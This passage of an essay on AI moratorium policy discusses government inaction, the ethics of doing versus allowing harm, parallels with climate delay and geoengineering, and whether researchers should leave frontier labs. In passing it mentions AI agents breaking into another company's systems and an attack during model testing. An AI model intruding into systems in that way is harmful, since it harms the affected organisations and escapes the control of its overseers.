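- not regulating it, as when a government leaves developers to the general law
- not negotiating about it, as when a state stays away from talks on international limits

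For a government, using AI and regulating it are separate decisions. A senator who never uses a chatbot could still write a detailed licensing law, and a government could buy AI for every ministry while refusing to regulate the companies that make it.

| Position | New frontier models | Existing models | Regulation of development | Talks on limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Forbidden | Allowed | Yes | Yes |
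| Sanders–Casar bill | Forbidden until an agency is ready | Unclear | Yes | Later |
| A ban at home by a state that avoids talks | Forbidden | Allowed | Yes | No |
| Rejection of all limits | Allowed | Allowed | No | No |

A government that rejects all limits may buy AI eagerly, but it is the only government in the table that neither regulates AI development nor negotiates about it.

### The argument in steps

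The argument that inaction is a choice runs as follows:

1. If a government does nothing, companies will continue to develop AI.
2. The government knows this, or could easily find out.
3. It could do something that would change the outcome.
4. Its inaction therefore has foreseeable effects that it could have altered.
5. A government has to justify the foreseeable effects of its conduct, so it has to justify inaction as well as action.

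Whether the first three statements are true depends on the government. The fifth is a moral claim that philosophers dispute. Even if all five are true, they show only that a government needs a reason for doing nothing, and it may have a good one.

### What political scientists count as policy

In 1972 the political scientist Thomas Dye defined public policy as "anything a government chooses to do or not to do". *Conceptualizing Public Policy*, a textbook chapter, calls this probably the best-known short definition. By Dye's standard, a parliament that votes down an AI bill has made AI policy as much as one that passes it. But because Dye specified "chooses", his definition seems to exclude a government that never considered the matter.

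McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, define inaction more broadly, as policymakers not intervening in an issue that is, or might be, their responsibility when they had other plausible options. They do not count the failure to take extreme and unprecedented measures, since otherwise every government would be guilty of endless omissions.

If a government leaves welfare payments unchanged while prices rise by 3% a year, the payments buy about a quarter less after ten years, although nobody voted for a cut. As algorithms improved, a fixed compute limit would weaken in a similar way, so a legislature that never changed the number would be loosening the law.

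McConnell and 't Hart distinguish five types of inaction. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Why the government does not act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | It prefers to wait, or to protect another goal | A ministry delays a licensing law until evaluators have better tests |
| Ideological | It believes the state should stay out | A governing party opposes AI rules on principle |
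| Imposed | Somebody powerful would block it | Legislators drop a bill because the president would veto it |
| Reluctant | It lacks the tools or the money | A regulator cannot hire anyone able to judge a safety case |
| Inadvertent | It has not noticed the problem | Officials never pass a warning on to ministers |

McConnell and 't Hart acknowledge that people often disagree about which type a case belongs to. A government that says it lacks the tools to regulate AI may simply not want to pay for them.

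Sometimes an issue never reaches the people who could decide it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined "nondecision-making" as the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. Their example comes from a study of a small American town whose school administrators had serious grievances. Rural values prevailed, few leaders were professionals, and the town settled every issue by unanimous vote. The administrators expected to lose, so they kept quiet, and the town never had to decide on their grievances.

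The same could happen in a government that sees AI only as a source of growth. Officials who worried about losing control of AI might learn that raising the subject hurt their careers. Ministers would then never see a proposal for a safety law, so they would never have to reject one. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish this situation from deciding not to act, so "policy choice" is not quite the right term for it. It may be worse than an open refusal, because somebody has to defend an open refusal.

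### Doing harm and allowing it

The claim that inaction needs justifying relates to an old dispute about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

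Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify a harm. The police can enter a home for reasons that would not justify a neighbour doing so, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Similarly, letting someone die may take less to justify than killing, even though Jones, who has no justification, is as bad as Smith. Quinn thought that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped. Without this difference, he argued, a person's body would in effect belong to the community, which could sacrifice him whenever others stood to gain more than he lost.

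Even on Quinn's view, a government that allows harm needs some excuse. Another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, called it a muddle to equate "I could have prevented it, but I did not" with having had nothing to do with it. So inaction needs a justification, though perhaps a weaker one than action does.

The difference between doing and allowing harm affects the case for a moratorium, because a halt could also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a rescue counts as doing harm or allowing it. In an example by Jeff McMahan, a firefighter puts a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy takes it away. McMahan counts this as doing harm, whereas somebody who cancels his own donation to a starving village only allows harm. A government that stopped a company from developing a cure would, like the enemy,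 be interfering with somebody else's rescue, though without malice. But unlike the net, the cure would not exist yet.

If a ban does harm and the absence of a ban only allows it, the distinction between doing and allowing harm favours leaving AI companies alone. The break-even calculation for a delay leaves out this distinction, because it counts a death from delay and a death from AI as equally bad. Someone who thought deaths caused by a ban were twice as hard to justify would require twice the reduction in risk. If AI would prevent every death, the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay would then rise from about 0.7 to about 1.5 percentage points.

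The law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule deny that the distinction between acting and declining to act works for governments. Writing about the death penalty, they argued that if executions deter enough murders, a state is morally obliged to carry them out. In their view, a private person can stay out of other people's affairs, but a government is always deciding what to permit and what to forbid, so a government that rejects executions in that case chooses a policy under which more people die. Similarly, they say, a court that refuses to stop a factory from polluting its neighbour's air has given the factory a right to pollute.

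A government with no AI laws still enforces developers' contracts, protects their data centres from trespassers and decides who can sue them. It is therefore choosing between sets of rules, and keeping the existing ones is one of the options.

But that does not make every harm a government permits as bad as one it inflicts. In *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, Steiker (2005) accepts that governments have special moral duties but denies that murders they fail to deter are morally equivalent to executions. *Killing in Good Conscience* adds the objection that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would also justify other injustices by the state. These objections would count against bombing a foreign data centre to enforce a moratorium, but much less against licences and inspections, which do not involve killing anyone.

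### Four governments

The argument fits some governments better than others. Suppose a government commissions a study of AI rules, debates the results and decides against legislation. It knew that development would continue and had the power to act, so its inaction is plainly a policy choice. It may even have chosen well, if the study showed that the proposed rules would do more harm than good. It should publish the study so that others can check. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown is also a choice, whatever the merits of his reasons.

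A second government has never considered the matter. This counts as inaction under McConnell and 't Hart's definition, but is hard to call a choice. How much blame the government deserves depends on what it could have known. Organisations do miss dangers outside their usual concerns. McConnell and 't Hart cite a study of the CIA before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that the agency was still thinking in Cold War terms and was unable to act on the threat from al-Qaeda. No government has time for every issue, and in 2015 few people would have blamed one for overlooking frontier AI. By December 2026 the heads of the leading companies were publicly asking for limits, so a large state could no longer claim it had not been warned.

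A small state with no AI companies or chip factories could ban frontier development tomorrow without changing the pace of AI. It is not responsible for failing to slow AI down, because it cannot do so, and McConnell and 't Hart would probably call its inaction "reluctant".

A government that lacks power over one thing may still be able to act on others. McConnell and 't Hart give the example of a government that cannot legally stop another country from putting one of its citizens on trial but can still use diplomatic channels. Similarly, a small state that cannot stop OpenAI could still sign a treaty, refuse to host data centres for companies avoiding another country's rules, or prepare its hospitals and banks for attacks by AI agents. It would need a reason for neglecting these measures, but not for failing to stop OpenAI.

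The last case is a state that bans frontier development at home but takes no part in international talks. Governments commonly combine action and inaction in this way. McConnell and 't Hart describe one that retrains the unemployed but makes no attempt to create jobs. If the state had frontier companies, its ban might push some of their work abroad, where it would have no inspectors. Since it would know this and could try to negotiate, it would have to explain its absence. It might answer that the talks were a sham, or that joining them would mean accepting weaker rules. If it never had any frontier companies, it would give up little and achieve little by banning development, and the talks would probably be its best chance of affecting the outcome.

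### Whether a demand to stop is a refusal to engage

A moratorium is a demanding form of regulation. Officials would have to define the forbidden systems, find the chips, inspect data centres and prosecute offenders. Diplomats would have to persuade rival states to accept the same rules, and somebody would have to decide when development could resume. Critics can reasonably call a plan like MIRI's unworkable or oppressive, but not disengaged, because a government that carried it out would be more involved in AI than any government is today.

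The charge that a moratorium is a refusal to engage fits better when the person demanding it has no idea how to enforce or end it. A legislator who voted to stop AI but refused to fund inspectors or talk to China would appear to solve the problem while avoiding the difficult part, since development would probably continue elsewhere or in secret.

Campaigners vary in how much they have specified about how a moratorium would work. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 set conditions for ending the prohibition but left enforcement to others. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill specifies penalties and conditions for ending the pause, but it doesn't define the "advanced" development that the pause would stop. A short statement does not need the detail of a treaty, since its purpose is to persuade officials to write one. Accusing its signatories of disengagement would be unfair if they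 supported that work, but fair if they dismissed questions about inspectors as somebody else's problem.

### When doing nothing is the better policy

The argument from inaction applies equally to people who reject all limits on AI. A government that leaves the pace of development to the market can foresee that companies will continue to train stronger models, and it has to defend that result. The difficulty of enforcing a moratorium is not a sufficient defense, because the government could instead choose licensing, compulsory testing or a limit on the use of AI to build its successors. Both sides therefore have to justify their positions, and the argument does not show whose justification is better.

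McConnell and 't Hart see no reason to assume in advance that action is better than inaction. They note that policymakers are often advised to let an intractable conflict "ripen" before trying to settle it, and to avoid knee-jerk responses to a crisis. Johan Rudolph Thorbecke, the 19th-century Dutch prime minister, kept his governments out of the arts on principle, and his successors have kept to that position. But before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, governments ignored warning signs in the American mortgage market, partly because they trusted markets to correct themselves. Governments held back out of conviction in both cases, so we cannot judge from their conviction alone whether they were right.

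A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous. Strict rules would cost 10 units and prevent the danger completely, while a disaster would cost 100. Never acting has an expected cost of 20, so acting immediately is better. But suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the danger was real, and that the government would then act if necessary. Let *h* be the chance that a real danger causes a disaster during that year. The expected cost of waiting is

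0.2 × [100*h* + 10(1 − *h*)] = 2 + 18*h*,

which is less than 10 as long as *h* is below 44%. If a disaster would cost 1,000 instead of 100, waiting is better only when *h* is below about 4%.

The numbers are invented, but they show how two careful governments could disagree. One that expected AI accidents to be limited and repairable could reasonably wait for better evidence, while one that feared extinction would have a much weaker case for waiting. Many opponents of the 2023 pause letter could have defended waiting on the grounds that any harm would be limited and repairable, because the models of the time could do little damage on their own. That defence is harder to make now that AI agents have broken into another company's systems.

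The calculation also assumes that the government pays for the research and acts on the result. If it waits without looking for evidence, it learns nothing during the year. Imposing the strict rules at the end of the year would then have an expected cost of 10 + 18*h*, which is never less than the cost of acting immediately. Never imposing them would have an expected cost of 20.

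## The comparison with climate inaction

Governments knew for decades that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet, and many put off doing much about it. Some critics think people who refuse to engage with AI are repeating that mistake. Supporters of a moratorium can instead compare the AI companies still racing ahead with the fossil fuel companies that kept drilling.

### Refusal as climate denial

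The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman makes the comparison most directly in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He describes how climate deniers kept retreating. First they said the planet was not warming, then that people were not the cause, then that the damage would be small, and finally that the problem was China's fault and too expensive to fix. He thinks left-wing intellectuals have retreated in the same way over AI, first calling language models parrots that could never reason, then saying no serious business would use them, and then calling the industry a bubble.

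Bregman extends the charge to calls for a moratorium. He argues that a company that cannot build a data centre in one place will build it in another, and that if democracies ban data centres altogether, autocracies will build them instead. He calls the refusal to engage "the left's version of climate denial".

The full comparison is that a blanket refusal of AI would repeat the response to climate change, which people knew about, hoped would go away, and left to those with the least reason to be careful. Other writers support parts of this. Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu, in Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, write that "ignoring AI will not make it go away" and would leave people easy to manipulate. The ecologist and programmer Alice Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, sympathises with people who boycott AI but doesn't believe boycotts will work.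 Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* warns that "tools and tactics abandoned by the cautious are often weaponized by the reckless". In charity.wtf's *Make AI boring again*, a programmer calls refusal by people in the technology industry "unilateral disarmament".

These four essays are mostly about not using AI, though Moore and Ogbunu even want it to be regulated. Only Bregman's argument is about a moratorium. Decolonial Futures, a collective, objects to campaigns that shame individual users, because corporations and armies would carry on regardless. That is a good objection to relying on a boycott, but a moratorium would restrict the corporations themselves.

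Bregman's argument treats two groups who disagree as one. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans compares the claim that AI "just predicts the next token" to the claim that carbon dioxide, at 0.04% of the atmosphere, is too scarce to matter. Both claims use a description of how something works as proof that it is unimportant. But people who think AI is a glorified autocomplete have little reason to fear superintelligence. The campaigners who want to ban superintelligence think AI is becoming extremely powerful, so in Bregman's story they are closer to Al Gore than to the deniers.

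Bregman's point about data centres moving elsewhere also applies mainly to a local halt. He wants AI treaties modelled on the nuclear ones, and he notes that nobody can produce advanced chips without machines made by the Dutch company ASML. A coalition that controlled those machines could use that control to enforce a moratorium, much as it would use control of chips under the MIRI draft.

People who dismiss AI's abilities can still be politically active. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, points to union organisers and activists who fight data centres, and says she is helping to shape rules on data and labour. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a reply to Kagan-Kans, adds that several states have proposed AI laws. These examples answer the charge that such people have disengaged from politics. But someone who expects AI to stall is unlikely to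 prepare for what happens if it doesn't. Kagan-Kans quotes the magazine *n+1*, which predicted in autumn 2025 that AI progress would stall, a few weeks before three much better models came out.

### Racing as continued emissions

In the reverse comparison, an AI company resembles a coal-burning power company because it keeps the profits from each new model but shares the risk with everyone else. Some support for this view comes from Bregman, who sets Gore's graph of carbon dioxide beside METR's estimates of how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By his figures, that length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to six hours in 2025, a 720-fold increase, or a doubling about every 3.8 months. He finds this graph scarier than Gore's, yet he wants democracies to build more data centres. These positions are compatible only because AI capability, unlike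 carbon dioxide, is also what customers pay for.

On this view, a moratorium resembles a halt to new coal plants. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, note that new fossil-fuel infrastructure with uncontrolled emissions is incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. A coal plant can run for decades, and its owners will resist closing it before they have recovered their investment. A ban on new plants avoids creating that problem while existing plants continue to supply electricity.

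A September 2026 column in The Progressive calls for something similar, although it doesn't mention coal. It demands a moratorium on new facilities and extra computing capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, environmental protection and transparency. Existing data centres could keep running.

A limit on new capacity, unlike a ban on training alone, would slow the build-up of chips that shortens breakout time and enlarges the jump at the end of a pause. But a company could claim that a new data centre was only for serving customers.

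### Where the two problems differ

Carbon dioxide does harm by accumulating. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC's) best estimate is that every trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.02°C. If everyone stopped emitting for a year and then resumed as before, the planet would stay about 0.02°C cooler than otherwise, even if nobody made any other use of the year. A one-year AI moratorium has no such automatic benefit.

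An AI agreement would need far fewer members than a climate agreement but much stricter compliance. According to Bregman, the United States has 74% of the world's AI computing power and China has 14%, whereas together they produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide. A climate agreement can tolerate a few holdouts because each country adds to warming roughly in proportion to its emissions. But a country with only 2% of the world's AI computing power might cause an entire catastrophe if it trained a system that nobody could control.

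Delay in regulating fossil fuels or AI benefits the companies that would have to obey the rules. People who burn fossil fuels can also leave much of the damage to later generations. AI developers who believe in the danger think it could harm them too, so they have a selfish reason to be careful that oil executives lacked. This weakens the claim that refusing to engage leaves AI to people with no reason to care.

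Climate science is much more certain than the study of AI risk. Wieners, Hofbauer and colleagues (2023) report in *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* that the IPCC expects a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 2–5°C, with roughly 90% likelihood. The top of that range is two and a half times the bottom, whereas estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ far more.

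The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* uses the comparison to dismiss both dangers. It argues that these predictions can't be proved wrong, because campaigners treat job losses as proof that AI is dangerous and the absence of job losses as proof that they acted just in time. This is a poor objection to climate science, since scientists have checked its forecasts against measured temperatures for decades. It is a fairer objection to some AI warnings, and campaigners could answer it by saying in advance what would change their minds.

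Fossil fuels also have better substitutes than frontier AI does. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, the writer Naomi Klein says fossil-fuel companies were panicking because solar power had become cheaper than gas, until new data centres gave them another market. A medical discovery that only a stronger AI model could make would have no similar substitute.

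Late action on climate change still helps because, as Wieners and colleagues point out, every tenth of a degree avoided makes a disastrous outcome less likely. Late action on AI could also limit harms that people can repair, such as cyberattacks, but it would be useless after a permanent loss of control. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* (2026) answers the claim that it is too late to stop AI by citing leaded petrol and asbestos, which governments restricted despite fierce industry opposition. These cases show that governments can take profitable products off the market, but lead and asbestos did their damage gradually, so a late ban still prevented a lot of it.

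### Discourses of delay on both sides

Lamb and colleagues describe 12 arguments used by people who accept that climate change is real but justify doing little about it. They drew up a first list from their own expertise, then refined it using news coverage and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. They sort the arguments into four groups, each a way of answering no to a different question.

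| Group | Question | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our job to act? | Individuals should change instead; other countries emit more; others would take advantage of us |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Are large changes necessary? | Technology will solve it; the fossil-fuel industry is part of the solution; we already have ambitious targets; voluntary measures are enough |
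| Emphasise the downsides | Is action worth the cost? | The poor will suffer; living standards will collapse; we must not risk losing public support |
| Surrender | Is it still possible? | Society cannot change that much; it is too late |

The AI Now Institute's *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of Sustainable AI* (2024) applies the idea to enthusiasts who say AI's benefits justify its environmental costs. But both sides of the moratorium debate use arguments from all four groups.

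Bregman redirects responsibility when he writes, "Stop the data centers in California, and they get built in Texas." Lamb and colleagues quote an Australian politician who similarly said that if his country stopped emitting, "other countries would simply increase their emissions". A National Education Policy Center page gives a cruder example. When an AI critic praised activists who had fought a data centre in Tucson, a fellow panellist replied that people shouldn't eat beef or fly to conventions.

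People who refuse AI can redirect responsibility too, by treating it as a matter of personal consumption. Decolonial Futures argues that focusing on individual abstention draws attention away from the large organisations doing the most harm. *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* defends individual refusal by arguing that not having to do everything is no excuse for doing nothing. Lamb and colleagues partly agree, since individual choices can build pressure for regulation. Bender's refusal to help companies test their products ("nor is it my job to do their beta testing") is different, because she takes on the job of helping people make decisions about AI instead.

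The second group covers solutions that leave the main problem in place. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, called the fossil-fuel industry "part of the solution". Bregman's demand that "the free world has to build" is similar, although he also wants public evaluators and treaties. On the other side, Moore and Ogbunu quote Jim Lee of DC Comics, who promised that the company would not support AI-generated stories or artwork: "Not now. Not ever". This promise may protect artists, but it has no effect on the training of frontier models. It would be a discourse of delay only if somebody offered it as a sufficient response to the dangers of AI.

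Campaigners can also cause delay by asking for too much. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, warned that insisting on transformation can crowd out smaller steps that would reduce emissions sooner. The AI equivalent would be a campaigner who opposed compulsory testing because it wasn't a ban. Stern says only evidence can settle whether small steps help or hinder larger ones, and cites solar panels, whose gradual spread is starting to transform energy systems. Compulsory testing could similarly train the inspectors a moratorium would need. But it could also give dangerous development a stamp of approval, as Westover and Sheffield fear.

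Moore and Ogbunu emphasise the downsides of refusal, which they say "will deny communities access to the tools the privileged are already using". Lamb and colleagues consider such appeals to social justice a form of delay if the speaker ignores the harm that inaction would do. Moore and Ogbunu don't ignore that harm, since they accept that AI could make inequality worse. An opponent of AI in The Revelator's *Do we really want to push our climate to the brink* is more one-sided, saying that using AI to tackle climate change is "like bombing a country in the name of ...".

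The last group is surrender. Cecile writes that "we cannot uninvent it, we cannot boycott it out of existence", and adds that we can barely regulate AI in any way that matters. She is right that nobody can uninvent AI, but governments don't have to do that to limit a few very large training runs. Opponents of AI sometimes also give up on regulation. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), which favours refusing to build harmful systems, doubts that a six-month pause would achieve much "given our lack of progress in regulating our way out of climate change".

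An argument can fit one of these groups and still be correct. The claim that China would benefit if the United States stopped alone redirects responsibility, but it is probably true. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that many of the arguments are partly true and that people may make them in good faith. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, add that the same arguments can reflect citizens' legitimate concerns.

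The typology also presupposes that action is necessary. Climate researchers had strong evidence for that before they began classifying the excuses. In the AI debate, people still disagree about whether a moratorium is necessary, and calling its opponents delayers assumes that it is.

### Solar geoengineering as a closer parallel

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It resembles frontier AI more closely than carbon emissions do. Some people hope it will prevent enormous harm, others fear it will cause such harm, and one country acting alone could affect everybody.

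Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering*, call for an international non-use agreement. The governments that signed it would:

1. stop their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology
2. ban outdoor experiments on their territory
3. refuse to grant patents for it
4. not deploy it, even if somebody else had developed it
5. oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions, including the IPCC's assessments

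More than 60 scholars launched the campaign in January 2022, and the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement website now claims more than 640 supporters.

Biermann and colleagues mainly argue that nobody could govern solar geoengineering fairly. Governments would have to agree on how much to cool the planet, for how long, and who would compensate the countries it harmed. The United Nations General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, and any of five countries can veto those of the Security Council. Biermann and colleagues also worry that hope of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Both concerns apply to AI. No institution has the authority to decide for humanity whether to build superintelligence, and companies that expect AI to solve alignment have less reason to slow down.

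Wieners and colleagues reply that rejecting geoengineering is also a choice and needs as much scrutiny as pursuing it. If the climate reacts more strongly than expected, governments may have to decide quickly whether to use geoengineering. Without research, they wouldn't know how to use it safely or have the evidence to resist pressure for a harmful scheme. Between 2008 and 2018, funders spent about $52 million on such research, less than 0.2% of what they spent on climate research in general. Wieners and colleagues disclose that they work in the field and have an interest in its funding, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting them. In *Geoengineering*, the law professor Edward Parson similarly warns that blocking research could make the use of geoengineering in a crisis "less informed, cruder, and more dangerous".

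An AI moratorium could create the same problem. If its members discovered that another state had secretly trained a much stronger model, they would have less experience controlling such systems than if they had kept developing frontier AI. The danger would be smaller if researchers could still study existing models.

However, geoengineering is easier than frontier AI to study without deployment. Researchers can use computer simulations and small outdoor experiments that don't change the climate. They can't examine a stronger AI model until someone has trained it, and even testing it can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The argument for research without deployment is therefore weaker for frontier AI.

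Parson also argues that extreme precaution can be justified when a technology threatens serious harm that nobody could mitigate and the alternative is known to be acceptable. He thinks a ban on geoengineering research fails this test because the alternative is worsening climate change. The alternative to new frontier models is a world with today's models, where people still die of diseases that better AI might cure, but which is at least familiar. By Parson's test, an AI moratorium is therefore easier to justify than a ban on geoengineering research, provided it works. If rival states carried on, the alternative would be living with whatever they built.

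A non-use agreement would also be much easier to establish for geoengineering than for frontier AI. Biermann and colleagues expect that disapproval from enough governments would discourage investors, and local opposition has already stopped a Harvard experiment planned in Sweden. Frontier AI is already an industry, and Anthropic's annualised revenue alone reached $45 billion in May, according to Bregman. A declaration without enforcement would be unlikely to deter an industry of that size.

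### Which parts of the comparison hold

The comparison with climate denial is fair for people who ignore evidence that AI is becoming more capable, and for governments that hear the warnings and make no plans. It is unfair to people who take the warnings seriously enough to want an enforced halt, even if they are wrong about whether a halt would work.

The reverse comparison is right about incentives. The companies that profit from continuing don't bear all the risk, and new infrastructure gives its owners a reason to resist later limits. But the comparison makes partial success look easier than it is. Closing half the world's coal plants would cut emissions from coal by about half, provided nobody burned more coal elsewhere, whereas if half the frontier developers stopped, the others might still build the same dangerous system a few months later.

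## Whether researchers and companies should refuse, leave or stay

A researcher who wants frontier development to stop can turn down a job at a frontier company or resign from one without waiting for governments to act, and a company can stop training models. Opponents object that somebody else will do the work, perhaps less carefully, which is also their objection to one country stopping alone.

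### George and Rotblat

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and cannot find a job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that a refusal won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

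If only consequences matter, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He thought each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we fail to stop others doing. In his view, a man who drops his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans make it efficient has lost his integrity.

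Williams could stipulate who would get the job and how hard that person would work, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat had to decide without knowing such things. He joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and in December he left Los Alamos. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious about the science, some because they hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

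Rotblat's departure probably did not delay the first test, which took place less than seven months later. He had agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, so he could not persuade any of them to follow. His influence came afterwards, through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

He had a clear reason for working on the bomb, and he noticed when it no longer applied. Many AI researchers say they are working to keep a reckless competitor or an authoritarian state from developing advanced AI first. Few say publicly what evidence would persuade them that this reason no longer applied.

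### Complicity, replaceability and influence

The argument from complicity is that people share responsibility for what they knowingly help to do, even if it would have happened without them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that each crew made very little difference to the number of deaths. If that excused each crew, nobody would be responsible for destroying the city. Mowshowitz applies a similar rule to AI in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop.

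The bomber crews meant to destroy Dresden, whereas AI researchers don't intend a catastrophe. Knowingly exposing people to a risk is usually less bad than setting out to harm them, but it still needs a justification. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor one, because it would excuse almost any wrong that other people were willing to commit.

The replaceability argument is stronger when it is about results. If a replacement would do the same work, a person's resignation can't make anyone safer, even if it eases that person's conscience.

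The argument from influence is that people inside a company can change what it does. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving (exit) or complaining (voice), and that exit can weaken voice. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's state railway, the customers who cared most about good service switched to the roads. The railway lost its most demanding critics, but because it could rely on public money, their departure put little pressure on it to improve. If its most worried researchers all resigned, a frontier AI company might similarly lose its strongest internal critics without coming under much pressure to change.

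Voice can fail too, though it has more force when the speaker might really leave. Hirschman described how officials with doubts about the Vietnam War became licensed dissenters inside President Johnson's government. Their colleagues could predict what they would say, heard them out and carried on as before.

This threat seems to work on AI companies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about careers that do good, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Many employees also want to do the right thing. He counts resignations and open objections among the most productive forms of pressure, considering how little effort has gone into them.

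But staff who speak up can lose their jobs. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Newsbeast's Greek report *«Καμπανάκι» από πρώην ερευνητές της OpenAI*, the company accused them of sharing sensitive information, mainly with an outside group evaluating its models. The researchers say this was part of their job. In a letter to the board, they asked OpenAI not to develop models whose reasoning people cannot follow, and warned that their dismissal would frighten remaining staff. OpenAI's head of research agreed entirely with their recommendations and said the company does not fire people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the leak, but the dismissals may still deter other employees from objecting.

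### A replaceability sum

This invented example combines the arguments from replaceability and influence. Suppose a year of one researcher's work brings the next dangerous model forward by two days. If she leaves, the company hires a replacement whose work has a fraction *r* of that effect, so her leaving delays the model by 2(1 − *r*) days. If she stays, she also persuades her team to run checks that shorten the necessary safety work by 0.3 days a year, and her replacement would not do this.

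If what matters is whether the safety work finishes before the model does, a day's delay and a day's less safety work are worth the same. She should then leave if

2(1 − *r*) > 0.3,

or if the replacement would supply less than 85% of what she does.

| Share the replacement supplies | Delay if she leaves | Safety time lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 days | 0.3 days | Leave |
| 80% | 0.4 days | 0.3 days | Leave |
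| 90% | 0.2 days | 0.3 days | Stay |
| 120% | None: the model comes 0.4 days sooner | 0.3 days | Stay |

The bottom row is George's situation, in which a more eager candidate is waiting to take the job. This situation is probably uncommon at AI companies, which pay experienced people a great deal because they are hard to replace.

Safety researchers are replaceable too, although people who use this argument to justify staying often forget it. Let *g* be the number of days by which someone speeds up the model and *v* the number of days of safety work she saves. If a replacement would supply the same share *r* of both, the net benefit of her staying is

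(1 − *r*)(*v* − *g*).

Replaceability now affects how much the researcher's choice matters, but not which choice is better. She should stay if she does more for safety than for capabilities, and leave if she doesn't.

The net effect of a resignation also depends on where the researcher goes and where her replacement comes from. If the company hires from a rival, the rival is left with a gap, so some of the delay moves there. The researcher who leaves might do safety work for a non-profit, or she might join another frontier company and change almost nothing.

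Researchers could delay a company much more by leaving together than by leaving one at a time. If 100 researchers left separately and each replacement supplied 90% of the lost work, the total delay would be 20 days. If they all left at once, the company would have fewer qualified candidates for each vacancy. If the replacements then supplied only half of the lost work, the delay would be 100 days, against 30 days of lost safety influence. This gives staff a reason to organise across companies. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) mentions one group that has started to do so, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

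Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and a researcher estimating her own influence has strong reasons to exaggerate it. The sum also leaves out what she might achieve by telling the public why she left, which in one recent case mattered more than everything the sum includes.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-4o. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and that he switched from training models to safety research a week before he left.

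In a thread on X, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic understood them well, he wrote, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this arrogant. In extracts printed in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he argued that nobody should rush alignment without "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

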